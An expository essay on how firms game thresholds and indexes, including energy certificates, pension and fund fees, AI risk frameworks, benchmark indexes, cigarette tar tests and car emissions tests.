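Houde's efficiency data came from the manufacturers' own reports, and for most of the program's history a manufacturer could certify its products by sending EPA a list. EPA began requiring independent testing in 2010, after government investigators found the program too lenient. Some of the bunching could reflect generous measurement, although a manufacturer that redesigns its whole range whenever the cut-off changes is clearly doing more than adjusting its figures.

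### Energy grades for homes

With homes, generous measurement is a more likely explanation. Sellers and landlords in the European Union must provide an energy certificate, which usually has a letter grade. In Ireland, an assessor enters a home's features into a program that estimates its yearly energy use per square meter, and the home gets one of 15 grades, from A1 to G, based on that estimate.

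Hyland, Alberini and Lyons (2016), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, matched these certificates to 77,444 home sales. They estimated how many homes should lie near each cut-off by fitting a curve to the rest of the distribution. They found about 817 more homes than the curve predicted just on the better side of the line between C3 and D1. This bunching was stronger at lines where the letter changed than at lines within a letter, such as between C1 and C2. It was strongest among existing homes, which their owners had mostly not altered.

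Hyland and colleagues concluded that assessors were being lenient. An assessor charges a flat fee and gains nothing from a higher sale price, but sellers want good grades and may recommend an assessor who provides them. Social housing, whose landlords don't use the grade to charge more rent, did not show the same pattern, so the software probably didn't cause the bunching. Sellers may have overestimated what a grade was worth, because buyers often paid no more for a home than for a similar one a grade lower.

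Collins and Curtis (2018), in *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, studied Irish homes whose owners had received grants for insulation or new heating. The ratings bunched at grade thresholds after the work but not before it, and Collins and Curtis found no conclusive evidence of cheating. They thought owners were aiming for a grade, perhaps with advice from assessors, who can see the score change as they enter each item. An assessor might tell an owner that a few low-energy light bulbs would be enough for a C.

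However, the before-and-after comparison can't show whether owners improved their homes or assessors inflated the ratings. Nobody had much reason to care about the earlier rating, so even a lenient assessor would have left it alone. Low-energy lighting was one of the items that jumped at the cut-offs, but the owner could have changed the bulbs or the assessor could have recorded bulbs that weren't there. An auditor would have to visit the homes to find out.

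French data suggest that rules and competition both matter. CAE (2024), a group of economists who advise the prime minister, examined about 13 million certificates. They estimate that manipulation accounted for about 24 percent of certificates close to a cut-off before July 2021, when the government required a single calculation method and made owners, agents and assessors legally liable for errors. The share then fell to 13 percent, equivalent to 1.7 percent of all certificates, even though France was starting to ban landlords from renting out the worst-rated homes, which gave them a stronger reason to cheat.

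Civel, Creti and colleagues found in *Certification, Manipulation and Competition* (2025) that manipulation was more likely where assessors faced more competition for clients. Better grades raised prices considerably, so sellers gained at the expense of buyers. Chapusot and Mengus argue that the harm to society is nevertheless limited. They find the risk of manipulation concentrated in electrically heated homes, which the French formula grades lower than equally well-insulated homes with other heating.

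### Who draws the line for AI models

Several cut-offs now apply to AI models. Developers sort their own models into risk levels, the industry consortium MLCommons grades models for safety, and EU law places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of computing to train. These cut-offs differ in who sets them and who decides where a model falls.

| Cut-off | Who sets it | Who measures | Room for judgment |
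|---|---|---|---|
| Printed mileage | Government | The maker, with the government's test | Little |
| Energy grade of a home | Government | An assessor, usually paid by the owner | Some |
| Developer's risk level | The developer | Mostly the developer | A great deal |
| MLCommons safety grade | An industry consortium | The consortium | Little |
| EU computing threshold | Lawmakers | The developer | Some |

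The risk levels come from safety frameworks, in which developers describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model is "High" in biology if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. This gives a developer a reason to find that its model is slightly below the threshold, much as a carmaker has a reason to get its mileage slightly above one. A carmaker can calculate how many hundredths of a mile per gallon it needs, but "meaningful help" has no unit, so developers have to judge whether their test scores show that a model can provide it.

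In the best-known borderline cases of 2025, developers chose the stricter category. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with the safeguards of its "AI Safety Level 3", saying it had not established that the model needed them but could not rule out that it did. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also as a precaution. Both companies had already been preparing the safeguards for some time, so the stricter choice was easier for them than it would have been for an unprepared developer.

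A company can also use its judgment to keep a model in a lower risk category after the model's scores have reached the cut-off. Anthropic set test scores in advance below which it would rule out that a model could automate entry-level research work at the company. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model had roughly reached those scores. Anthropic ruled it out anyway, relying partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the job. The employees may well have been right, since a test can be too easy. But a carmaker has no such discretion over a rating of 29.49, and the people who used it here worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

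AI developers can also change the framework that sets their risk categories, whereas a refrigerator maker has to wait for the government to change the efficiency grades. Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security requirement to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracked. It had rated GPT-4o slightly above the line between low and medium risk in that category. Both companies announced these changes, and neither change proves an intention to game the framework, because a requirement can turn out to be impractical or badly aimed.

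Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the dangerous level. The early alert makes it harder for a model to reach a dangerous level unnoticed, but Google still decides whether it has.

### Safety grades in words

MLCommons leaves developers much less discretion. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to hazardous requests. The grades run from "Poor" to "Excellent", and most of the cut-offs are relative to a reference system built from smaller open models. A chatbot is "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many unsafe answers as the reference system, and "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1 percent of its answers are unsafe. MLCommons runs the official test itself, using 12,000 prompts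 that it keeps secret.

Suppose the reference system gives 120 unsafe answers to the 12,000 prompts. A chatbot that gives 61 is then graded "Good", and one that gives 59 is graded "Very Good". A developer that cuts its chatbot's unsafe answers from 59 to 12 makes it about five times safer by this measure but gets the same grade. A chatbot that would average 60 unsafe answers over many such tests will typically give about 52 to 68 on a single one, so its grade could easily change by chance with a new set of prompts.

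A developer that knows its chatbot is close to a grade cut-off could fix a few frequent failures to reach the next grade and stop there. MLCommons has not caught anyone doing this, and the fixes would still make the chatbot a little safer.

### A threshold for computing

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer just over the threshold could avoid these duties by cutting training from 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations to 0.99 × 10²⁵, which would make almost no difference to what the model can do.

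A developer whose model is above the cut-off can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the cut-off as one that does. Lawmakers also anticipated some ways around the cut-off, so operations used to fine-tune a model or generate artificial training data count toward the total.

However, developers count the operations themselves, and guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 accept estimates they believe to be accurate to within 30 percent. If a developer reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10²⁵ without the developer having broken the rule. The margin is reasonable because operations are hard to count exactly, but it is very wide compared with the hundredth of a mile per gallon that separates 29 from 30 on a sticker.

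Trimming a training run to stay under the threshold would be pointless for the largest developers. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its biggest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and getting under the threshold would have meant cutting almost three quarters of them, which would have produced a much weaker model. Developers of mid-sized models have more reason to trim, and they can also get more ability from each operation by training a small model on the answers of a large one. That is a common and legitimate way to make models cheaper, so a developer whose model falls just under the threshold is not necessarily avoiding the law.

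### Too few models for a bunching test

Researchers need a large dataset to observe bunching, as Collins and Curtis point out. If 64 percent of the products near a cut-off are on the favorable side, as with the big three's city ratings, a researcher needs about 100 such products for a good chance of telling the pattern from luck. If the share is 54 percent, as it is among all makers, the researcher needs about 1,400. The full dataset must be larger, because these counts include only products near a cut-off. On the mileage sticker, which has a cut-off halfway between each whole number and the next, about one car in five is that close.

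Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and each releases a handful a year. Even if 20 models were close to the same cut-off, at least 15 would have to be on the favorable side before luck became an unlikely explanation. If developers were bunching as strongly as the big three did, a sample of 20 would reveal it only about one time in five.

The measurements are another obstacle. Sallee and Slemrod had unrounded results from one official test, while each AI developer has its own levels and tests, and the levels often don't correspond to any single score. Outsiders mostly depend on estimates of how much computing a model used. The research group Epoch AI publishes many of these, but even the ones it is confident about may be off by a factor of three, far too imprecise to show whether a model fell just short of 10²⁵.

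With so few models, researchers would learn more by following each one through development, as Sallee and Slemrod followed individual cars from year to year in Canada. This would require the developer's successive test results and the dates when it learned that the model was close to a cut-off.

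## Moving charges between reported and unreported fund fees

An investment fund can lower a reported fee and make up the difference with another charge that the label omits or buyers tend to overlook.

Investors can pay for a fund in several ways. A charge on contributions takes a share of each deposit, so a 5 percent charge on $1,000 leaves $950 to invest. A charge on the balance takes a share of the whole account every year. A sales commission pays the broker or adviser who sold the fund, often through a charge on contributions, which American funds call a front-end load. Trading costs arise when the fund buys and sells investments, and include brokers' commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices.

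The best-known fee figure for American funds is the expense ratio, a fund's yearly operating expenses divided by its average assets. It covers the manager's fee, administrative costs such as record-keeping and legal work, and any annual fee for marketing and distribution. It excludes front-end loads, which the prospectus lists separately, and trading costs, which the prospectus's fee table omits. A fund with $100 million in average assets and $1 million in operating expenses has an expense ratio of 1 percent, whether it spends $50,000 or $500,000 on brokers' commissions.

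### One index for two fees in Mexico

Mexico's government combined two pension fees into one official number and then changed the formula. From 1997, workers in formal jobs had 6.5 percent of their salary paid into personal retirement accounts at private firms called Afores, which the workers chose themselves. Investment rules were so tight that returns hardly differed between firms, yet fees were high. *Sales Force and Competition in Financial Product Markets* (Hastings, Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2013) reports that a year after the launch, Afores took an average of 23 of every 100 pesos workers contributed. The firms had more than 90,000 sales agents, and contact with them made workers less sensitive to price.

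Afores charged one fee on contributions and another on the balance. They quoted the contribution fee as a percentage of salary, which made it look small. A fee of 1 percent of salary was 15.4 percent of the contribution, because the contribution was only 6.5 percent of salary. Which Afore was cheapest also depended on the worker's salary and balance. Someone with a good salary and a small balance mostly paid the contribution fee, while someone who had left formal work made no contributions and paid only the balance fee.

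The pension regulator, CONSAR, published an "equivalent fee" to spare workers the arithmetic. This was the balance fee that, charged alone, would leave a reference worker with the same amount after a set number of years as an Afore's two fees together. CONSAR originally used a period of 25 years, but from July 2005 the official index used one year, which made the numbers about three to five times larger and the gaps between firms easier to see. CONSAR put a table of the new index on the front page of every account statement, and workers who wanted to switch Afores had to sign a form stating that they had seen and understood it.

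In *Fettered Consumers and Sophisticated Firms*, Duarte and Hastings (2012) found that the shorter period also changed the weight of each fee. An Afore takes the contribution fee once from each peso but takes the balance fee from the same peso every year, so the balance fee matters much more over 25 years than over one.

| Index | Effect of one more point of contribution fee | Effect of one more point of balance fee |
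|---|---|---|
| 25-year | +0.56 | +1.01 |
| One-year | +2.07 | +0.99 |

The new formula changed the firms' ranking before any of them had changed a fee. Banorte Generali, for example, went from 14th of 15 to eighth.

Suppose an Afore cuts its contribution fee by 1 point and raises its balance fee by 1.75 points. The one-year index falls by 2.07 − (1.75 × 0.99), or about 0.34, so the Afore looks cheaper. The 25-year index would have risen by about 1.2. The effect on what workers pay in a year, in pesos, depends on their salary and balance:

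| Worker | Salary | Balance | Saved on contribution fee | Added balance fee | Change in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small balance | 100,000 | 48,000 | 1,000 | 840 | −160 |
| Large balance | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 | +2,500 |
| No formal job | 0 | 48,000 | 0 | 840 | +840 |

Only the first worker gains from the change. The one-year weights imply a similar reference worker, with a salary about twice the balance. Anyone whose balance is more than about 57 percent of a year's salary loses. A worker who contributes 6.5 percent of salary a year reaches that level in about nine years, ignoring fees and investment returns.

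### How workers and Afores responded

Duarte and Hastings used a 10 percent sample of account records from 2004 to 2006 to see which firms people switched to. Before the change, 40.4 percent of switchers moved to an Afore with a lower index. After it, when the official index was the one-year version, 63.6 percent did. But more than a third of that group, 22.9 percent of all switchers, moved to an Afore that Duarte and Hastings expected to cost them more.

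The index still helped on average. The share of switchers who moved to an Afore that was cheaper for them rose from 41.6 to 55.9 percent. These figures also imply that about 15 percent of switchers chose an Afore that had a higher index but was cheaper for them. The index therefore ranked the old and new Afores in the wrong order of cost for nearly two in five switchers.

Workers similar to the reference worker gained the most. Among switchers who always had a formal job, the median switcher before the change chose an Afore that would cost about 10 days' wages more by retirement than their old one. Just after the change, the median switcher chose one that would cost about 19 days' wages less. For people who had no formal job during the period, the median saving was almost zero. They also moved toward Afores with lower contribution fees, although they weren't making any contributions.

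Afores needed approval to change their fees, so most of their response came at the start of 2006 and again a year later. They cut contribution fees and raised balance fees, which lowered the index for workers who were shopping around and raised more money from those who weren't. Only about 10 percent of account holders switched in a year, and people without formal jobs, who paid the balance fee but no contribution fee, hardly ever did.

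Duarte and Hastings also estimated which fees would have earned each Afore the most. Every firm did best with no balance fee under the old index, but with no contribution fee and a balance fee of between 1.5 and 3.4 percent under the new one. The new formula was enough to reverse the result even if workers gave the index no more attention than before. The Afores' actual fees didn't shift that far, and Inbursa left both of its fees at 0.5 percent.

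The paper's abstract says that the firms' response "erased gains to consumers from increased price sensitivity", but its results support a narrower claim. Expected costs were 13.5 percent lower overall under the fees of December 2007 than under those of June 2005. They rose by 43.5 percent for women and 50.2 percent for men in the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and fell by 14 to 22 percent for the other groups.

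In June 2005, three Afores (Mexican pension fund managers) with almost half of all accounts charged no fee on balances, so their customers paid nothing while out of formal work. A new balance fee hurt low-paid workers most, because they spent more time outside formal jobs and were less likely to switch Afores.

Mexico later abolished the contribution fee, through a 2007 law that applied from March 2008. Afores could no longer swap one fee for the other, but workers without formal jobs lost the option of an Afore that charged them nothing. CONSAR also began to compare Afores by net return, the investment return after fees. From 2022 the government capped the balance fee at the average charged by comparable pension systems in the United States, Colombia and Chile. The average fee fell from about 0.81 percent to 0.57 percent.

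*The Effects of Regulating Hidden Add-on Costs* (Ko and Williams, 2013) offers a theoretical case for combining disclosure with a cap. It models a market in which some customers overlook an optional extra charge, such as a penalty fee. If the government makes firms disclose the charge, some customers learn to avoid it, and firms raise the basic price to make up for the lost revenue. This can leave customers who still overlook the charge worse off. A cap alone can also do harm, because firms that disclosed the charge voluntarily may stop. In the model, a cap never does harm if disclosure is already compulsory, and compulsory disclosure never does harm if the cap is tight enough. These results assume that disclosure costs nothing and the cap is never below the cost of providing the service. The Mexican fees were not optional extras, so the model fits them only loosely.

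### From sales commissions to annual fees

American funds similarly moved charges from a fee that buyers noticed to one they mostly didn't. Until 1980, investors paid most selling costs through front-end loads. Then the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US fund regulator, adopted rule 12b-1, which let funds pay for distribution out of their assets every year. The SEC's *Mutual Fund Distribution Fees; Confirmations* (2010) explains that the SEC expected funds to use the rule for particular problems, such as periods when investors withdrew more money than they put in. The first plans typically charged 0.25 percent a year or less and paid for advertising and printing. Later plans charged more, paid brokers for sales, and often replaced the front-end load.

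An investor with $10,000 who pays a 5.3 percent load, the average maximum for stock funds in 2009, loses $530 on the first day. An annual fee of 0.75 percent costs about $75 in the first year, but after a little more than seven years it has reduced the account by as much as the load would have, and investors who stay longer pay more. Many funds also charged people who sold early, so selling before then did not always save money. Supporters of the annual fee correctly argued that it let investors spread the cost and invest more of their money at the start.

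Barber, Odean and Zheng (2005), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, compared US stock funds' fees with the amount of new money they attracted. Funds with higher front-end loads attracted less, but operating expenses made no difference. According to a 2003 University of Michigan press release, the share of fund assets in load funds fell from 91 percent in 1962 to 35 percent in 1999, while operating expenses rose by more than 60 percent.

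However, Barber and colleagues found that operating expenses did reduce new investment when the money did not go to marketing. When funds spent it on advertising, the ads attracted more customers than the cost put off. A fund that raised its annual fee to pay for advertising could therefore grow faster than one that kept the fee low.

Despite the shift, the fund industry's trade association calculated that the average yearly cost of owning a stock fund, including loads, fell from 2.32 percent in 1980 to 1.19 percent in 2004 (ICI, 2005). The main reason was that investors paid less in loads. Measuring the saving accurately requires counting both loads and expense ratios, because loads alone overstate it and expense ratios alone don't show it.

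Funds could also use annual distribution fees to get around a limit on loads. The NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, had capped front-end loads at 8.5 percent but did not count these annual fees, so funds could collect more in total than the cap allowed. New NASD rules in 1992 limited the annual fee to 0.75 percent, plus up to 0.25 percent for service, and counted distribution fees toward a combined limit.

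### Paying through trading commissions

Some funds that had reached these limits then paid for sales through trading commissions, which are in neither the load nor the expense ratio. A fund paid a broker more than a trade cost to carry out, and in return the broker promoted the fund to its customers. The SEC's *Prohibition on the Use of Brokerage Commissions To Finance Distribution* (2004) cites a staff estimate that such payments made up about 20 percent of what funds spent on distribution each year. The SEC banned the practice later in 2004.

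Funds can still pay for investment research in this way. Suppose the fund with $1 million in expenses spends $100,000 of it on research. If it instead gets the research from its broker by paying $100,000 more in commissions, its expense ratio falls from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, but its investors pay the same total.

Research can be worth paying for. In *What do Soft-dollars Buy?*, Edelen, Evans and Kadlec found that the extra commissions of relatively active funds were associated with better returns, but also that some funds used commissions to hide expenses. *Disclosure and agency conflict* (Edelen, Evans and Kadlec, 2012) later found that payments hidden in commissions hurt returns significantly more than payments reported as expenses. That suggests managers spend less carefully when the cost doesn't appear in the expense ratio, so moving expenses into commissions can make investors worse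 off as well as misinform them.

### Temporary waivers and the SEC's current rules

A fund manager can also lower the expense ratio by giving up part of the fee for a while. If a fund normally costs 0.9 percent a year and the manager waives 0.4 percentage points, an investor with $10,000 pays about $50 in the first year instead of $90. If the waiver ends, the investor pays the full fee unless they notice and move the money, which may mean paying tax on any gains. Some agreements let managers recover waived fees from the fund later, typically within three years.

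Fee waivers save investors money while they last, and managers sometimes grant them for reasons other than making reported fees look lower. When interest rates were close to zero, many money market funds waived fees because their investors would otherwise have lost money. But waivers were also common when rates were higher. The economist Susan Christoffersen found in 2001 that more than half of money fund managers voluntarily waived fees, which improved their funds' net returns in a market where small differences in return attract customers.

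SEC rules limit how funds may present a fee waiver. The fee table in a prospectus must show total annual expenses before any waiver. A fund may add a lower figure underneath only if the waiver will last at least a year from the date of the prospectus. An accompanying example shows the expenses, in dollars, on a $10,000 investment over one, three, five and ten years, and it may count the waiver only for as long as the manager has committed to it.

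Funds had more freedom in how they advertised fees until July 2024, when they had to start complying with rules the SEC adopted in October 2022. An advertisement that gives fee figures must now include the maximum sales load and the total annual expenses before waivers. The fund may also print the lower figure after waivers, but not more prominently, and it must say when it expects the waiver to end. The same rules require shareholder reports to give the yearly cost of a $10,000 investment in dollars and as a percentage.

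A 2012 reform made fees more prominent by requiring workplace retirement plans to give savers summaries of fees and performance. In *Out of Sight No More*, Kronlund, Pool and colleagues found that savers then paid more attention to expense ratios, but also to short-term performance, which is a poor guide to future returns. The effect was weaker in plans that offered many funds.

The US fee table still leaves out trading costs. Instead, the prospectus reports how much of the portfolio the fund replaces in a year, with a warning that frequent trading may mean higher costs. Readers can use this figure to compare how much funds trade, but not to find out what the trading costs.

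### Negative trading costs in the European Union

The European Union put trading costs on the label. Since 2018, sellers of many packaged investments have had to give small investors a key information document of up to three pages, and most ordinary funds came under this requirement in January 2023. Their previous document gave an "ongoing charges" figure that, like the US expense ratio, left out trading costs. The new document includes them, but the measurement rule at first allowed the reported cost to be negative.

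Commissions and taxes are easy to add up, but the cost of trading at a worse price than the market price is harder to measure. The EU rule compared the trade price with the market price when the fund sent the order. Suppose a fund orders shares when the market price is €100, and the price falls before the trade goes through, so the fund buys at €99.80. If the commission is €0.05, the rule gives a cost of −€0.15 per share, even though the fund paid the broker and may have paid more than the market price at the moment of the trade.

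Price movements can distort the three-year average that the rule uses, because they can be much larger than the trading costs. Lucky and unlucky movements should cancel out over enough trades, but if a share price typically moves by 1 percent before an order goes through, and a fund makes 100 independent trades, chance alone will typically shift the average by about 0.1 percentage points. That can be as much as the actual cost of trading a large company's shares. Funds that tend to buy when prices are falling will also look cheaper to run than funds that buy when prices are rising, even if both pay their brokers the same.

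A fund could therefore report a low or negative cost without trying to game the figure. Revised rules from January 2023 aimed to keep the reported total at or above explicit costs, such as commissions and taxes. This removes the most absurd results, but much of the noise above that minimum remains.

### Weights in an AI index

Some public rankings of AI models combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. The weights determine how much a developer gains from each kind of improvement, as they did for Afores in CONSAR's index. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights of its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), which together contain nine tests. For tests that score separate tasks, dividing the test's weight by its number of tasks gives the amount that reliably solving one more task adds to the overall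 score.

| Test | Weight | Tasks | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt, research problems in physics | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific computing | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| FrontierCode, changes to real software | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| HLE-Diamond, difficult exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| AutomationBench, office work across several apps | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |

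Solving one more physics problem raises the index score as much as answering 25 more exam questions or completing about 33 more office tasks. The physics problem may also be far harder, so a developer trying to raise its score would weigh the points against the work needed to earn them. It could also look for skills that count in more than one category. Terminal-Bench-Science counts toward science and Terminal-Bench 4.0 toward coding, but in both a model works by typing commands into a computer. Together, the two tests make up a quarter of the index.

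The index's weights can also reward guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, counts for 10 percent of the index, and the hallucination rate counts for 5 percent. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. A developer could therefore raise its model's index score by getting it to guess more often, as long as accuracy rose by more than half as much as the hallucination rate. That trade might suit a student preparing for a quiz but probably not a lawyer checking a citation.

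Other abilities have no weight in the index. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and languages other than English separately, so a developer that makes its model much better in Swahili doesn't raise its index score. Similarly, better vegetables didn't raise the soup maker's label score.

Users whose priorities differ from the weights in the total score have the same problem as Mexican workers who differed from the reference worker. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science, 31.7 for general and 26.0 overall. If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories shared the rest equally, the model would score 30.9. If science counted for half instead, it would score 21.7. Users can do this calculation with their own weights because Artificial Analysis publishes the category scores.

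The comparison with Mexico has limits. An Afore could raise one fee to pay for a cut in the other, while a developer can often improve a model at several things at once. Artificial Analysis also runs the tests itself and revises the index often, so a developer can't count on today's weights when it plans a model for next year. Revisions can also change the scores of models that haven't changed. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade some answers in August 2026, scores rose slightly. The weights show which improvements would raise a score most, but they aren't evidence that developers have chosen what to improve on that basis.

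An index that weights every item equally gives firms an incentive to start with the easiest and least risky disclosures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in 2023, rated AI developers on 100 yes-or-no items worth one point each. A developer earned one point for disclosing what kinds of input its model accepts, such as text or images, and one point for disclosing the sources of its training data. Any user manual lists the input types, but disclosing data sources can help competitors and expose the developer to copyright suits.

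## Products designed for the test: cigarettes, cars and appliances

Some fields on a label come from a laboratory test, because nobody can measure how much fuel or electricity each buyer's product uses. A laboratory can test only a few conditions, and a maker that knows them can design a product that does well in those conditions and worse in others.

Suppose a refrigerator uses 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year, both in the test and in people's kitchens. Its maker adds a feature that cuts consumption by a fifth, but only at the temperature of the test room. Kitchens are that warm 2 percent of the time. The figure on the label falls by 100 kWh, but the owner saves only about 2 kWh a year. For a feature like this, the ratio of real to reported improvement equals the share of ordinary use that happens under test conditions.

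Makers design products for the test to different degrees. Some tune a product to perform best under the known test conditions. Some choose the most favorable setup or reading that the measurement rule's tolerances permit. In the most extreme cases, the product detects the test and switches to a special mode until it ends.

### The smoking machine

In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told cigarette companies that they could state tar and nicotine yields if they measured them with a particular machine. The machine takes one two-second puff of 35 milliliters every minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length (FTC notice, Federal Register, 2008). The FTC did not think that people smoked like this, but no known test could reproduce human smoking, so it settled for a uniform test that would at least let smokers compare brands.

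Cigarette makers lowered the readings partly by putting tiny holes in the filter, so that each puff draws in air along with the smoke. The testing machine's holder leaves these holes open, but many smokers cover some of them with their lips or fingers, often without knowing they are there. Smokers also want a certain dose of nicotine, so they take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs when each puff contains less of it.

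Here is how the difference could add up for an imaginary cigarette whose puffs are half air when all the holes are open:

| | Machine | Smoker who covers half the holes |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of a puff | 35 ml | 50 ml |
| Share of air from the holes | 50% | 25% |
| Smoke per puff | 17.5 ml | 37.5 ml |
| Puffs per cigarette | 10 | 12 |
| Smoke per cigarette | 175 ml | 450 ml |

The smoker draws more than two and a half times as much smoke as the machine.

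Jarvis and colleagues (2001), in *Nicotine Yield From Machine-Smoked Cigarettes and Nicotine Intakes in Smokers*, measured nicotine intake in about 2,000 smokers in England by testing their saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Cigarettes that yielded an average of 0.14 milligrams of nicotine in the machine gave smokers about 1.17 milligrams, and those that yielded 0.91 milligrams gave them about 1.31. The machine yield of the second group was 6.5 times that of the first, but smokers' intake was only 12 percent higher. Smokers who draw in more smoke for the nicotine also get more tar.

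Using vented filters did not break the test's rules. Brown & Williamson went further with its Barclay brand, which it advertised as having 1 milligram of tar. Barclay's filter had air channels that a smoker's lips squeezed shut but the testing machine's holder left open. The FTC concluded that the correct rating was probably between 3 and 7 milligrams, and in 1985 a federal appeals court agreed that the advertising was deceptive. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had known that smokers of "light" brands compensate, and had misled the public about it.

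The FTC proposed changes to the test in 1997. Cigarette companies wanted to keep it as it was, and health agencies asked for a broader review first. In 2001 that review concluded that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had brought no apparent benefit to public health. The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008. The four major American manufacturers objected, and one warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would choose its own way of measuring. That worry is reasonable for most labels, but the FTC's test had already failed at its purpose, because smokers couldn't use the results to tell which brand would give them less tar and nicotine.

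Canada kept machine testing but added a second, harsher test in 2000, with 55-milliliter puffs every 30 seconds and the vents taped over so they can't lower the result. The machine still smokes every brand in the same way, so the test doesn't reflect how people's smoking varies from brand to brand.

### Europe's gap between test and road

In the European Union, a new car's official fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions come from a laboratory test on rollers. Until 2017, the test lasted about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration and long stops, in a room at 20 to 30°C.

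The rules let carmakers lower their emissions figures in several ways. Before the laboratory test, carmakers measured the car's resistance on a track to set the rollers, and they could use low-resistance tires and a smooth surface. They could start the laboratory test with a full battery, so that the engine had less charging to do, and leave out the weight of optional equipment. They could then declare emissions up to 4 percent lower than they had measured. Each allowance is small, but the effects compound. Five allowances worth 4 percent each would reduce the declared figure for a car that really emits 160 grams per kilometer to about 130.

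The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, has tracked the gap for years. Its latest update, by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, uses two sources. One is a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. The other is the fuel meter that the EU has required in new cars since 2021, with data from about 8 million vehicles. The gap is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official figure, here without plug-in hybrids:

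| Registered in | Official test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' logs | 37% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' logs | 30% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' logs | 8% |
| 2023 | New | Drivers' logs | 12% |
| 2021 | New | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2022 | New | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Fuel meters | 19% |

Traffic, hills and cold weather could explain a steady gap, but not one that grows ninefold in 15 years. The two rows for 2018 also suggest that the test is responsible, since drivers did not change their habits overnight. In 2017, ICCT researchers expected the new test to roughly halve the gap but warned that its loopholes might let the gap grow again, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). The gap initially fell by more than they expected.

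Some of the growth in the gap between test and road emissions under the old test had causes other than gaming. If air conditioning and hills add 10 grams per kilometer, the gap is 6 percent for a car that tests at 160 grams and 8 percent for one that tests at 120, so the percentage grows as cars improve. Systems that switch off the engine at red lights do save fuel, but they saved more in the old test, which had long stops, than they do on an open road.

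It is less certain how fast the gap has grown under the new test. ICCT (2024) used drivers' logs to put the gap at 14.1 percent for 2022, while the 2026 analysis of data from the same website puts it at 11 to 12 percent for 2021 to 2023. The meters show a larger gap than the logs, probably because the logs come mostly from private owners, and company cars tend to have larger gaps.

Between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions under the old test fell by 26 percent, but emissions on the road fell by 12 percent, a little under half as much.

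The gap also varies by brand, which makes the official figures less useful for choosing a car. From 2021 to 2023 it averaged 9 percent for Toyota and 26 percent for Renault and Fiat. A Toyota and a Renault with the same official figure of 120 grams could therefore emit about 131 and 151 grams on the road. This doesn't prove Renault and Fiat gamed the test more, because the brands sell different kinds of cars to different kinds of drivers.

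### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or an engine, have by far the largest gap between official and on-road emissions. Díaz and colleagues found that their on-road emissions were 265 percent above the official figure for cars registered in 2021 and 401 percent above it, or about five times as high, for cars registered in 2023. The official figure depends on an assumed share of distance driven on electricity.

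Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer on its engine and none on its battery. If the formula assumes that owners drive 88 percent of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 24 grams. If they actually drive only 30 percent on the battery, the car emits 140. The campaign group T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives similar averages for cars registered in 2024, with 24 grams in the test and 145 on the road.

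The engine may also run while the car is officially using up its battery. According to Öko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025), the rules require a minimum share of the energy in that mode to come from the battery, but they don't require any share of the distance to be purely electric.

A carmaker can benefit from this without tampering with anything, by selling plug-in hybrids to people who seldom charge them and counting the low official figures toward its emissions target. The EU had planned a stricter formula, but on November 28, 2026, the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2030, according to Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*.

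### Who gained from gamed emissions

A buyer who trusts a flattering figure will spend more on fuel than expected and may pick the wrong car. Even so, Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, find that gaming probably left European buyers better off. Carmakers had to lower the average official emissions of the cars they sold. Gaming cost them less than better technology, and competition passed some of the savings on to buyers through lower prices.

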